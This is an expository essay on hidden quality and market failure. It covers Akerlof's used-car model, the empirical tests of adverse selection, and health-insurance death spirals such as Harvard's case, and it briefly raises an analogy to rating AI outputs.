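# Hidden quality and market failure: adverse selection, the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem and the evaluation of AI outputs

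## Markets as optimizers, and what hidden quality changes

Hidden quality is quality that one side of a transaction cannot observe when it has to decide. The buyer of a used car cannot see how the last owner treated the engine, and an insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives. Economists have studied such markets since the 1960s because hidden quality undermines the best-known argument for letting people trade as they like. According to that argument, buyers and sellers who pursue their own ends, coordinated only by prices, can reach an outcome that serves them all without aiming at it. Adam Smith's image for this was the invisible hand, though Stiglitz (1991) points out in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* that Smith used the term only once in *The Wealth of Nations*. Twentieth-century economists turned the idea into a theorem with explicit assumptions, including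 that buyers know what they are buying.

### How prices coordinate strangers

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained the mechanism with a shortage of tin. Whether a source of tin has dried up or somebody has found a profitable new use for it, the price rises. A manufacturer who sees only the price finds that some of his uses of tin are no longer profitable, and switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer and more expensive, so its users economize too, and the adjustment spreads to goods that have no obvious link with tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without anyone ordering them to, and hardly any of them know the cause.

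Hayek was impressed by how little each person needed to know for the adjustment to work at all, though he did not think it perfect. Still, the user of tin in his story has to know that what the dealer delivers is tin, and he cannot learn this from the price.

Laboratory markets behave in much the same way under the right trading rules. Gjerstad and Shachat describe two early experiments in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain privately. Prices varied widely, and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith kept each buyer's valuation and each seller's cost private but made all bids, asking prices and sales public. Prices soon approached the competitive level, at which the amount on offer equals the amount people want to buy, and the traders captured nearly all the gains.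 No trader could have calculated that price, because none knew the others' costs and valuations. Each buyer did know exactly what a unit was worth to him, because the experimenter had told him.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists use a modest standard to judge whether an outcome "serves everyone". A change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such improvement is possible.

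Suppose Ann has nine loaves of bread and one cheese, and Ben has one loaf and nine cheeses. Both like to eat bread and cheese together, so we can measure each person's satisfaction by multiplying their number of loaves by their number of cheeses. Each starts at 9. If Ann trades four loaves for four of Ben's cheeses, each has five of both and a satisfaction of 25, which is a Pareto improvement. No further Pareto improvement is possible, because any division of the ten loaves and ten cheeses that raises one person's satisfaction above 25 lowers the other's below 25.

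A price can bring them to this point without anyone working it out. With these tastes, each wants to spend half of their wealth on each good. At a price of one cheese per loaf, each owns goods worth ten cheeses and wants five loaves and five cheeses, so together they want exactly the ten loaves and ten cheeses available. At two cheeses per loaf, they would together want only 7.5 loaves but 15 cheeses. Some bread would go unsold, cheese would run short, and the price of bread would fall.

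The first welfare theorem generalizes the example. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, states that if a competitive equilibrium exists, and if everything that bears on costs or on people's satisfaction has a price in the market, then no other allocation would make all participants better off. He adds that passing up a change that would benefit everyone is plainly a mistake, but it does not follow that every efficient outcome is good. For example, it would also be Pareto efficient for Ann to own all the bread and cheese.

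The proof is short for an economy in which people only exchange what they already own. Suppose another allocation of the same goods made everybody better off. Each person's new bundle must then cost more, at market prices, than that person could spend, since otherwise he or she would have bought it. If *p* is the list of prices, *w* is what a person owns at the start and *x* is the new bundle, then *p·x* > *p·w* for every person. Summed over everyone, the new bundles cost more than all the goods in the economy. But they consist of those same goods, so they must cost the same. This contradiction shows that no such allocation exists, even though the economy has no planner and nobody in it is pursuing the common good.

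It does contain assumptions, and each of them supports a particular step.

**Price-taking** means that people trade at the going prices as if their own decisions had no effect on those prices. Without it, a person's failure to obtain a better bundle no longer shows that the bundle was too expensive. A farmer who owned all the cheese in a town could gain by holding some back to keep the price up, and people willing to pay more than a cheese cost him would go without. Ann and Ben would bargain because there are only two of them, but the assumption fits a town with a thousand people like each of them.

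The proof needs **a market for everything that matters** so that it can add up costs and leave nothing out. Arrow's example of a missing market is immunization. Someone who refuses it endangers others as well as himself, but he does not have to pay them for the added risk. The requirement is much harder to meet when the future is uncertain. Arrow notes that the theorem then holds only if people can buy insurance against every event that affects them, and many such policies do not exist.

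**Known quality** is a premise of the claim "otherwise he or she would have bought it", since people can choose the better bundle only if they can recognize it. Arrow observes that consumers in the competitive model can tell the qualities of goods apart. Licensing doctors would then be superfluous at best, because nobody would hire the people a license excludes. In reality, physicians know far more than their patients about what a treatment will achieve, and both sides are aware of it.

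This last assumption is weaker than perfect knowledge. Stiglitz points out that the standard mathematical version of the theorem, by Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu, assumes only that what happens inside the market does not change people's beliefs. A buyer of next year's wheat may be unsure about the weather, and the theorem can still hold, because the price of wheat does not affect the rain. But when quality is hidden, the price can change what buyers should believe. When the price of used cars falls, the owners of good cars are the first to keep them, so a buyer should expect a worse car. This effect is central to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

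### A fair test when information is scarce

Now suppose Ben also has enough spoiled cheeses to fill any order, and Ann cannot tell them from good ones until she cuts them open at home. He has no reason to give her good ones, so if she trades four loaves for four cheeses, she will have five loaves and only one edible cheese, and fall from 9 to 5. She expects this and refuses. Both stay at 9, although a swap that would take both to 25 is physically possible.

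By the ordinary standard this outcome is inefficient, but that standard compares it with what someone who could see which cheeses are good could achieve, and only Ben can see that. Suppose instead that a planner knows no more than Ann. The planner can order only a number of cheeses, and Ben picks which ones. No such order makes Ann or Ben better off without hurting the other. The outcome is therefore *constrained Pareto efficient*, meaning that a planner who faces the same limits of information as the traders cannot improve on it.

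That is the fairer test, because nearly every market with hidden quality automatically fails the ordinary one, and we can't learn from that failure whether anyone could do better. In *Incomplete Markets*, Magill and Shafer (1991) make the parallel point about economies in which people cannot insure against every risk. They argue that plain Pareto efficiency is "too demanding" there because it gives an imaginary planner far more freedom to move resources than the markets allow. The planner in their test may choose only a fee and a set of financial assets for each person. People then trade goods at whatever prices balance supply and demand, and the planner cannot change the result.

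A government with no more information than private firms can still have powers they lack. Some economists have objected that a government could improve on the market only if it had been tacitly given knowledge or abilities that firms do not have. Stiglitz answers with the example of cigarettes. An insurer that wanted its customers to smoke less could require them to buy cigarettes from it at an inflated price, but it could not stop them from buying elsewhere. A government can tax every packet sold without knowing who smokes. Stiglitz seems right that the difference in powers is real and does not depend on better information. Whether actual governments would use the power well is a separate question from whether an improvement exists, and his reply leaves it open.

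With Ann and Ben, the market passes the constrained test, even though the result is dismal. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) proved in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that such cases are the exception. Markets usually do worse than they could, even after we allow for what people cannot know.

### What is hidden, and when it comes to light

Two problems of hidden information are easily confused because both can leave an insurer with more claims than it expected. *Adverse selection* occurs when the decision to take part in a market depends on hidden quality, so that worse items or risks are more likely to be on offer at a given price. A health plan that charges everyone the same premium is good value for people who expect to be ill but poor value for those who expect to stay well, so healthy people are less likely to join. Arrow describes how competition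 makes this worse, because rival plans could attract the lower-risk people by offering them a lower premium. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, uses "hidden information" for the cause and "adverse selection" for the consequence.

*Moral hazard* is hidden action after a deal is made. Arrow's example is fire insurance. Householders have little control over whether a fire breaks out, but carelessness makes one more likely, and those with full insurance have less reason to be careful.

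Fire insurance illustrates the difference between adverse selection and moral hazard. If a town required every household to hold the same policy, adverse selection would disappear because nobody could choose whether to take part, but moral hazard would be as strong as before. If the policy were voluntary and inspectors could watch every stove, households would no longer benefit from carelessness, but those with dangerous wiring would still be the most eager to sign up.

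Goods also differ in when the buyer can learn their quality. The economist Nelson distinguished qualities that a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those he cannot. A good whose quality the buyer can inspect beforehand is a *search good*. An *experience good* is one whose quality the buyer learns by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives wine as the example. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), gives repair services as the standard case. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

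Many purchases mix the three. A shopper can read a wine's label in the shop and judge its taste at dinner, but may never learn whether the grower kept pesticides off the vines. The mixture matters because the remedies differ. A customer who dislikes the wine can change merchants, and the fear of losing customers gives a merchant reason to sell good wine. A driver who has paid for a needless gearbox is satisfied because he doesn't know it was needless, and he may well recommend the garage. Even where buyers could learn from experience in principle, they may have too few chances. Arrow remarks that patients do not have enough severe illnesses to become good judges of treatment.

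### An optimizer that wants nothing

A market is a common example of an optimizer without desires. Although the people in it want things, the market itself has no goal, but it can still move resources to the uses that yield the largest gains from trade. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers, except that no program could sell below its cost or pay more than the item was worth to it. The auctions still achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction and owed little to the traders' motives or intelligence.

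Gjerstad and Shachat dispute that reading. Prices in the simulations did not settle down. Their standard deviation within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in sessions with people. A more damaging objection is that the organizers of a real market could not impose the restriction, because they do not know what an item is worth to each buyer and so cannot forbid her to pay more than that. The restriction instead describes a trader who turns down losing deals, and programs without it did not reach efficient outcomes.

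In other words, a market can work even if its traders have very little intelligence, but somebody in it has to recognize a bad bargain and refuse it. Ann could avoid bad bargains only by refusing every bargain, including the good ones. If she had trusted the look of the cheese, the same pursuit of gain that leads people to economize on tin would have filled her larder with spoiled food, even if Ben meant her no harm.

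The conditions under which a market produces good outcomes therefore matter for any process that optimizes under a judge who sees only part of the result. Developers now train language models to produce outputs that people rate highly, but the raters often cannot check those outputs. This training might fail because of hidden quality in the same way a market does, in some other way, or not at all.

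## Used cars: Akerlof's model and its tests

Ann refused Ben's cheese because he had many spoiled ones and could choose which cheese to hand over. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that trade can also break down when each seller has a fixed stock of goods, cannot alter their quality and only decides whether to accept the going price. His sellers own used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. He chose the car market, which he called a "finger exercise", because cars are easy to picture. Other economists have since tested the idea on real vehicles.

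### A market in which nothing sells

Akerlof's main example has two groups of people. The first owns all the cars and the second would like to buy them. Each car has a quality *x* between 0 and 2, and every quality in that range is equally common. An owner values a car at *x*, measured in money, and a buyer values the same car at 3/2 of *x*. If both could see that a car had quality 1, any price between 1 and 1.50 would leave both better off.

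However, only the owners can see quality. Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, all cars sell at a single price *p*, and owners offer only cars that they value at *p* or less. The cars on the market then range in quality from 0 to *p*, with an average of *p*/2. A buyer who understands how owners behave expects this average and values it at 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4. That is less than *p*, so she does not buy. At a price above 2, owners would offer every car, but average quality would be 1 and a buyer would pay at most 1.50, so no car sells at any price.

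Suppose the price starts at 1.50, the value to a buyer of the average car. Owners keep the cars whose quality is above 1.50, so the average quality on offer is 0.75, and a buyer will pay only about 1.13 for that. At 1.13 more owners withdraw, the average drops to 0.56, and the price falls to 0.84. Each round cuts the price by a quarter and removes the best of the remaining cars. Economists call this *market unraveling*. In Akerlof's model, buyers foresee this and do not trade at all.

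If the owner of a car of quality 1.8 sold it anyway, he would slightly raise the average quality and therefore the amount buyers would pay for every car on the market. But almost all of that benefit would go to other sellers, while he would give up a good car for less than it is worth to him. Akerlof argues more generally that when buyers judge goods by their average quality, the reward for quality goes mainly to the sellers as a group.

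### When neither side knows

Cars still sell if their owners cannot see their quality either. Each owner then expects a quality of 1 and will sell at any price above that. All the cars come to market, so their average quality is 1 and buyers value them at 1.50 each. In Akerlof's version, the price settles between 1 and 1.50, depending on how much money the buyers have. If they can afford all the cars, every car is sold, and the two groups together gain half a unit of value per car. When only the owners know quality, that entire gain is lost.

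Trade doesn't require everyone to be completely ignorant. Akerlof adds that the cars still trade if buyers and owners hold the same beliefs about each car, even when those beliefs differ from one car to the next. For example, a car with a worrying noise sells for less.

Trade stops because owners know more than buyers and use that knowledge to decide what to sell. Complaints about bad cars are therefore poor evidence of adverse selection, because some buyers would end up with bad cars even if sellers knew no more than they did.

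### How the outcome depends on the numbers

The market collapses completely because of the particular numbers Akerlof chose. Suppose the worst car has quality *a* instead of 0, while the best still has quality 2. At a price *p* between these values, the cars on offer range in quality from *a* to *p*. Their average quality is (*a* + *p*)/2, which a buyer values at 3(*a* + *p*)/4. She is willing to pay *p* if that value is at least *p*, which means *p* ≤ 3*a*. If enough buyers have money, competition among them raises the price until it reaches 3*a* or every car is for sale.

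With *a* = 0 the limit is zero, as before. With *a* = 0.5 it is 1.50, and the cars with qualities from 0.5 to 1.50 trade. These are two thirds of all the cars, but selling them yields only a little over half of the possible gains, because better cars gain more value when sold and the best ones go unsold. With *a* = 1 the limit would be 3, which is higher than the quality of the best car. At a price of 2 every owner will sell, the average quality is 1.5 and buyers value it at 2.25, so all the cars trade.

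A larger gap between buyers' and owners' valuations can also keep the market from collapsing. If quality again ranges from 0 to 2 and buyers value a car at *k* times its quality, they value the average car on offer at *kp*/2, which is at least the price only if *k* is at least 2. When *k* is exactly 2, buyers break even at any price up to 2. When *k* is higher, competition among them raises the price until every car is for sale.

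| Range of quality | Value to buyers, relative to owners | Cars that trade | Average quality of traded cars | Average quality of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.5 times | none | none trade | 1 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.5 times | two thirds | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 times | all | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 2 | more than twice | all | 1 | 1 |

These cases show the difference between two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the cars on sale are worse on average than all cars, which requires only that some owners of better cars find the price too low. The second is that the market vanishes, which in this example also requires that the worst cars be worthless to everyone and that buyers value cars at less than twice what owners do. Neither happens when quality runs from 1 to 2, although buyers still cannot tell one car from another. The actual used-car market has plainly not vanished,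 so empirical work has concentrated on the first claim.

### Looking for the missing good cars

Sales records do not show hidden quality, so most researchers have looked at what went wrong with vehicles after the sale. The earliest tests used pickup trucks, as Lacko (1986) recounts in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission. Eric Bond (1982) compared trucks bought used with trucks still owned by their first buyers. If owners sell bad trucks and keep good ones, the trucks bought used should need more repairs. After controlling for age and mileage, Bond found no significant difference in major engine repairs.

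Michael Pratt and George Hoffer disputed this in 1984. They combined four kinds of repair, weighted by typical cost, and compared trucks that had changed hands within the past year with all other trucks. The recently traded trucks had significantly more repairs. But Pratt and Hoffer did not control for age and mileage, and older trucks need more repairs whether or not they were recently sold. In his reply, Bond found that recently traded trucks had higher repair spending only if they were more than ten years old.

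Bond thought that sellers' reputations and other market forces had kept bad trucks from driving out good ones. Lacko pointed out that the data could not show this, because if sellers knew no more about their trucks than buyers did, bad trucks would not have driven out good ones even without those forces.

Lacko designed his own comparison to separate the two explanations. A stranger who sells one car through a newspaper ad has no reputation to protect, while someone who sells to a friend or relative has to face the buyer afterward. If sellers know about hidden faults, the cars sold through ads should be worse. Lacko used a national telephone survey from 1979–80, in which buyers rated their car's mechanical condition at purchase on a scale of one to ten and reported what they had since spent on repairs.

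For cars one to seven years old, Lacko found no significant difference between those bought through ads and those bought from friends and relatives. For cars eight to fifteen years old, the difference was large. Buyers gave the cars from ads an average rating of 5.5, compared with 6.6 for the others. They had repaired 62 percent of the cars from ads and 37 percent of the others, at an average cost per car of $265 and $80 respectively. The gaps remained after he allowed for age, mileage and the state of the bodywork, though the sample of older cars included only 58 from ads.

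Lacko also examined the prices of the newer cars. Each extra point for the condition of the body and interior, which a buyer can see, was associated with a price about 8 percent higher. Mechanical condition made no detectable difference to the price, even in sales between friends. He inferred that sellers of newer cars face about as much uncertainty as buyers. This is Akerlof's case of symmetric information, and it would explain why these cars trade normally without relying on reputation.

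The result for older cars is harder to interpret. As Lacko points out, people who can do their own repairs may seek out bad cars, and a seller is more likely to reach them through an ad than among friends. Such buyers would know what they were getting, so hidden information would not explain the cars' low quality. Lacko planned to test this by checking whether worse cars sold for less, but he did not have the data for cars more than seven years old, the only ones that showed a quality gap.

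His survey also allowed a test of a Wisconsin law that required dealers to disclose known defects. Cars from Wisconsin dealers were no better than cars from dealers elsewhere. The evidence for older cars is weak because the sample contained only 13 from Wisconsin dealers.

### Prices at a dealers' auction

Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, studied an auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Each car spends about a minute and a half on the auction block. Bidders can look under the hood and listen to the engine, but they cannot drive the car. The seller has had plenty of time to examine it.

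Genesove compared sellers who had different reasons for selling. New-car dealers take used cars as part payment, and they sell many of the older ones at wholesale auctions because their customers want something more recent. Dealers who handle only used cars can offer those older cars to the public, so they have less reason to send a good one to auction. Bidders who understand this should pay more for an older car from a new-car dealer than for one that looks the same from a used-car dealer.

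A survey of dealers in the region confirmed the difference in behavior. Among 1984 models, new-car dealers sold 55 percent of their trade-ins wholesale, while used-car dealers sold 28 percent. The gap was narrower for 1985 models and not significant for 1987 and 1988 models.

In the summer of 1989, a few months before the survey, Genesove had recorded the winning bids on 893 cars. For 1984 cars, new-car dealers received about 17 percent more than used-car dealers for comparable cars. For 1987 and 1988 cars he found no significant premium, which fits the survey. But the survey also implied a premium for 1985 cars, and the premium he found was small and statistically insignificant. When he tested 1984 and 1985 together, the *p*-value was 0.11, meaning that results at least this favorable to the theory would occur about one time in nine if there were no adverse selection. Genesove called this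 "weak evidence", which seems fair.

### Swiss inspection records

Emons and Sheldon (2002) had a better measure of quality than owners' recollections or dealers' bids. In the Swiss canton of Basel-City, official inspectors check every car at regular intervals, and they check some cars again when the owners sell them. Emons and Sheldon obtained the results of 5,333 inspections of cars from 1985. Inspectors found no defects in 75.1 percent of the cars checked routinely, 52.7 percent of those sold privately and 83.3 percent of those sold by dealers.

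The gap between private sales and routine checks barely narrowed when Emons and Sheldon controlled for mileage, engine type and make. This gap is the clearest sign in any of these studies that private owners sell worse cars than they keep, although only 165 of the inspections involved private sales. Dealers' cars may have done well because the dealers found and repaired faults before the inspection, as Emons and Sheldon acknowledge.

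We still cannot tell from the inspections whether the buyers were deceived, because some may have knowingly bought a car in poor condition. Emons and Sheldon therefore looked at how soon people resold used cars. Someone who discovers a hidden fault may try to resell the car, and buyers should discover most such faults early. They estimated that the chance of a resale fell by around 37 percent during the first year of ownership. Buyers were also almost 30 percent less likely to resell a car that inspectors had checked shortly before the purchase.

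This pattern could also arise without hidden faults. Some people change cars often, whatever condition the cars are in. They sell early, leaving owners who were always going to keep their cars, so the resale rate falls even if nobody discovers anything about their car's quality. Emons and Sheldon tested for such differences between owners and concluded that they were not a problem. But the standard error of their estimate was nearly twenty times the estimate itself, so the test cannot rule them out.

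Emons and Sheldon concluded that the lemons problem exists but is not widespread. Owners resold only 160 of the 1,161 used cars in the sample, though other owners may have been dissatisfied but found reselling too much trouble.

They also describe Fabel and Lehmann's (2000) study of advertisements, which found lower average prices for used cars on the internet than in print. Fabel and Lehmann argued that online markets are easier to search but more exposed to adverse selection. Lower prices are consistent with adverse selection, but easier searching could lower prices by itself, so the comparison does not show that the cars online were worse.

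### The nearly new car

The evidence for adverse selection tends to be better for older vehicles, but Akerlof began his paper with the puzzle of why cars that have just left the showroom sell for much less than new ones. People usually put this down to the joy of owning a new car. Akerlof suggested that the buyer of a new car does not know whether it is a lemon but forms a good idea after owning it for a while. If nearly new cars sold for as much as new ones, anyone with a lemon could sell it, buy another new car and have a better chance of getting a good one. The price of nearly new cars must therefore be lower, so the owner of a good one cannot get what it is worth and keeps it.

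Offer (2007), in *The Markup for Lemons*, objects that the studies of trucks, auctions and inspections do not test this example. The vehicles in those studies were typically more than a year old, and mostly older than that. Buyers do not expect such a vehicle to be as good as new, and a repair after the sale may result from ordinary wear that the seller knew nothing about. A car that has just left the showroom is a lemon only if the factory made it badly. Offer argues that the right test is whether cars lose an exceptional share of their value at the very beginning.

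Offer collected prices from American and British trade guides of the 1950s and 1960s. A new car typically lost 30 to 40 percent of its value in the first year if the owner sold it back to a dealer. He attributes much of this loss to the gap between the dealer's retail price, which the owner paid, and the wholesale price, which the owner received. The gap covers the dealer's staff, premises, repairs and any warranty. For American cars it was about 17 percent of the retail price at one year old and 32 percent at five years. Somebody who bought a five-year-old car from a dealer and sold it back the next day would have lost nearly a third of the price, so large resale losses were not limited to new cars.

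When Offer compared like with like, cars usually didn't lose a larger share of their value in the first year than in later years. There were exceptions in the late 1960s, among American Fords and more generally in Britain. He suspects that special conditions in those years caused them, such as heavy discounts on the list prices of new British cars.

Offer also doubts that lemons were common enough among new cars to affect prices, especially since a buyer with a factory warranty could have the fault repaired and had little reason to sell the car. He complains that Akerlof's argument is hard to refute because it is compatible with three outcomes: no trade in nearly new cars, trade at a steep discount, or normal trade under warranties.

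Offer is right that evidence about ten-year-old trucks cannot explain the price of a month-old car. His own data do not cover month-old cars either, since the youngest used cars in his guides were a year old. He also goes too far in calling the evidence from earlier tests absent or, at best, weak. That is a reasonable description of the auction prices, but not of the Swiss inspections. Akerlof's model with qualities from 0 to 2 requires only that an owner know of a fault the buyer cannot see, whether it came from the factory or from years of neglect.

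### Why owners still sell good cars

Americans bought about 16 million used cars in 1986, according to figures Genesove cites. The owners in Akerlof's example sell only because the price exceeds what the car is worth to them. Real owners also sell because they are moving abroad or need the money, and such sales bring good cars to market. Genesove's model of the auction depends on a similar motive. His dealers value quality exactly as the bidders do, so if none of them had surplus cars to clear, they would sell only to take advantage of the bidders, and no trade could occur.

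A small number of these sales can keep Akerlof's market from disappearing. In the earlier example, qualities range from 0 to 2 and buyers value a car at 3/2 of its quality. Suppose now that one owner in ten has to sell at whatever price the market offers. These owners' cars have an average quality of 1. The other owners sell only if their car is worth no more than the price *p*, so a fraction *p*/2 of them sell, and the cars they sell have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers then break even at a price of about 0.79. At that price, about 40 percent of the other owners sell, and 46 percent of all the cars change hands. Adverse selection is still severe, since the cars sold have an average quality of only 0.53, about half that of the whole stock.

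Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) explained the motive to sell by including new cars in the model. Akerlof assigns the used cars to the people who value them less. In Hendel and Lizzeri's model, people choose what to own, and those who care most about quality buy new cars. When such a car ages, its owner would rather have another new one, and so is willing to sell it to somebody who cares less about quality. Owners still keep the better cars longer, but the used market never shuts down, and many cars can be traded.

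Hendel and Lizzeri's model also implies that unreliable makes should lose value faster and change hands less often, because buyers have more to fear from them. Emons and Sheldon report that neither Hendel and Lizzeri's own data nor the Swiss records confirm this. Porter and Sattler (1999) predicted instead that owners of cars that lose value quickly should sell more often, to return to the quality they prefer. Their data supported that prediction, which does not depend on hidden quality.

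## Health insurance: death spirals and why most markets survive

In health insurance, unlike the used-car market, the buyers usually have the better information, because they know more than the insurer about how much care they are likely to need. An insurer therefore cannot work out what a policy will cost without knowing who will buy it. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, contrast this with computers. An employer can sensibly give all staff the same fixed subsidy towards a computer of their choice, because a better machine costs the same amount extra whoever picks it. A generous health plan, however, costs more partly because sicker people pick it. If its premium rises, the healthier members tend to leave first, and the plan can unravel as Akerlof's car market did. Economists call this a *death spiral*.

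### Harvard's most generous plan

In the early 1990s about a fifth of Harvard University's employees belonged to a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan that gave them a wide choice of doctors. The rest belonged to health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which restricted the choice more. Harvard absorbed much of any difference in premium between plans, but it had a deficit in its benefits budget. From 1995 it paid the same amount toward every plan, and employees paid the whole difference themselves. Cutler and Reber (1998) studied the effects of this change in *Paying for Health Insurance*.

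The table shows premiums for a family policy in 1995 dollars. The extra cost in the last two years is for middle-income employees under the new rules, and the enrollment figures for those years come from Cutler and Zeckhauser.

| Year | Premium of the generous plan | Average HMO premium | Extra cost of the generous plan to an employee | Share of employees in the generous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
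| 1992 | $6,430 | $5,860 | $439 | 20% |
| 1993 | $6,267 | $6,274 | $453 | 20% |
| 1994 | $6,395 | $6,227 | $519 | 20% |
| 1995 | $6,238 | $5,395 | $1,017 | 15% |
| 1996 | $7,251 | $5,281 | $2,167 | 9% |

The HMOs started the spiral by cutting their premiums by about $800 in 1995, while the generous plan's premium barely changed. Two unions with about 3,000 members did not accept the new rules until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. Among families already under the new rules, the generous plan's share fell from 25 to 21 percent in 1995. Among the union families, it stayed at 11 percent that year, then fell to 4 percent once they also had to pay the full difference in premiums.

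The people who left were healthier than those who stayed, though not as healthy as the employees who were already in HMOs. Those who switched after the first change were 46 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed and 41 for the established HMO members. Without them the plan lost money in 1995, Blue Cross/Blue Shield raised its premium by 16 percent, and more people left. The insurer found that this second group had cost it $1,893 each in their last year, compared with $2,648 for those who remained. The plan lost money again in 1996, and the insurer and the university agreed to close it.

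Some of the relevant information was not hidden. Harvard knew its employees' ages and could have contributed more for older ones, but it paid the same for everyone. As Cutler and Reber point out, ignoring a known fact has the same effect on the market as not knowing it. Age explained only part of the gap in spending between those who left in the second round and those who stayed. It predicted a gap of about 9 percent, but the actual gap was 29 percent.

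### Whose money Harvard saved

To judge whether the plan's end was a loss, Cutler and Reber needed to know how much more it cost to treat the same person in the generous plan than in an HMO. Earlier research put the saving from an HMO at about 10 percent, which implied an efficient price difference of about $550 for a family. Under the old rules, the difference at 1995 premiums would have been $472. So the old price was roughly right, and at the new price, people left even though they valued the plan at more than its extra cost. Suppose a family would pay $800 for the wider choice of doctors, and providing it costs $550. If the family leaves because the price is $2,167, it gives up $800 of value to save $550 of resources, a net loss of $250.

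Cutler and Reber used their estimates of demand to put the total loss at $165 per insured worker, or about 4 percent of baseline spending, if nothing replaced the plan. But three HMOs began to cover some care outside their networks, and 7 percent of employees chose that option. Allowing for this reduced the estimate to about $100, or 2 percent.

Meanwhile, Harvard's premiums fell by 5 to 8 percent relative to what the same insurers charged typical employers nearby. The savings more than covered the loss, so the university could have compensated everyone who missed the old plan and still had money left. But when an insurer accepts $300 less for the same care, $300 moves from the insurer's owners to Harvard, and no doctors' time or medicine is saved. Executives at the insurers told Cutler and Reber that the cuts had come out of profits, and some said they had bid low to win market share. In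 the published paper, Cutler and Reber therefore treat the fall in premiums as a transfer and count only the loss from adverse selection.

That reversed the conclusion of Cutler and Reber (1996), the working-paper version of *Paying for Health Insurance*, which had weighed the premium savings against the loss and found that the reform raised welfare overall. The later accounting is better if the savings did come from profits. The conclusion could change again in the long run, because insurers under pressure from many employers might find cheaper ways to provide care, which would be a real saving.

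*Death Spiral or Euthanasia?* raises a more basic doubt. It examines a large employer that began to adjust its contributions for employees' health risks. This should have helped a generous plan that was suffering from adverse selection, but it made no discernible difference. The study suggests that in some supposed death spirals, workers were steadily leaving plans that would have been inefficient for almost all of them anyway. This objection applies to Cutler and Reber's estimate because the 10 percent figure did not come from Harvard. If HMOs saved much more than that, many of the departures were efficient. Still, a fifth of the families in the first group kept the plan in 1995, even though it cost them an extra $1,017. Some may not have got around to switching, but very likely more than a few wanted the plan.

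### Where a spiral stops

Suppose people's expected annual medical costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Each person values insurance at $1,000 more than his or her expected cost, because it removes a risk. Insurance is then worth more to everyone than it costs to provide, so everyone should have it.

If everyone buys, the average cost is 5, so an insurer can break even at that price. But people who expect costs below 4 value the policy at less than 5, so they leave. The average cost of the rest is 7. An insurer that sets next year's price from this year's claims will charge 7. Everyone with costs below 6 then leaves, and the average rises to 8. At a price of 8, the average rises to 8.5. Each increase is half the size of the one before, so the price approaches 9. At 9, the fifth of the population with costs between 8 and 10 stays insured, and their average cost is 9.

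Now suppose people value insurance at their expected cost plus 5. Even someone who expects no medical costs will pay 5, which is the average cost, so nobody leaves. If the extra value is *v*, the price settles at 10 − *v* and the insured share is *v*/5, until *v* reaches 5 and everyone is insured. Akerlof's market disappeared because the gain from selling a car shrank to zero for the worst cars. Here part of the market survives because even the sickest person gains *v* from being insured.

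Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Mark Cullen (2010) developed a way to draw such a market as a set of curves and estimate them from data. Line people up from the most to the least eager to buy, and let *q* be the share who are insured. In the example with an extra value of 1, the curves are:

- Demand, or what the last person to join would pay: 11 − 10*q*
- Marginal cost, or what that person is expected to cost: 10 − 10*q*
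- Average cost of everyone insured: 10 − 5*q*

Competition pushes the price down to average cost, so the market settles where demand meets the average-cost curve, at *q* = 0.2 and a price of 9. But someone ought to be insured if demand exceeds marginal cost, which it does for everybody. The market therefore leaves out 80 percent of the population and loses a gain of 1 on each of them, or 0.8 per member of the population.

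The average-cost curve slopes down because the customers most eager to buy are also the most expensive to insure. This slope is the sign of adverse selection. A researcher can measure the slope without knowing what individual customers privately know, provided that prices change for reasons unrelated to health, as they did at Harvard. The number of people who buy at each price gives the demand curve, and their claims give the average cost at that price.

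If the government in this example makes everyone buy insurance at 5, the sickest fifth gain most, because their premium falls from 9 to 5. Everyone else with expected costs above 4 gains too. The 40 percent with expected costs below 4 lose, because they have to pay 5 for insurance they value at less than that. Someone who expects no costs loses 4. The government cannot compensate the losers individually if it cannot tell who they are.

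A milder policy would not avoid this. Any premium that attracts more than a fifth of the population is lower than the average cost of covering the people it attracts, and a general tax to cover the shortfall would hurt the healthiest. So if the government can use only premiums, subsidies and taxes that are the same for everyone, this market is constrained Pareto efficient, even though it achieves only a fifth of the possible gains. With an extra value of 5, the mandate would hurt nobody because everyone would already buy insurance.

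The case for a mandate looks stronger if we ask people before they know their own health. Cutler and Zeckhauser argue that people would then want protection against turning out to be a high risk as well as against medical bills. In the example, someone who does not yet know her costs has an expected gain of 1 under the mandate and 0.2 in the market. No insurer sells protection against being a high risk to adults who already know a good deal about their health.

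### What claims records can reveal

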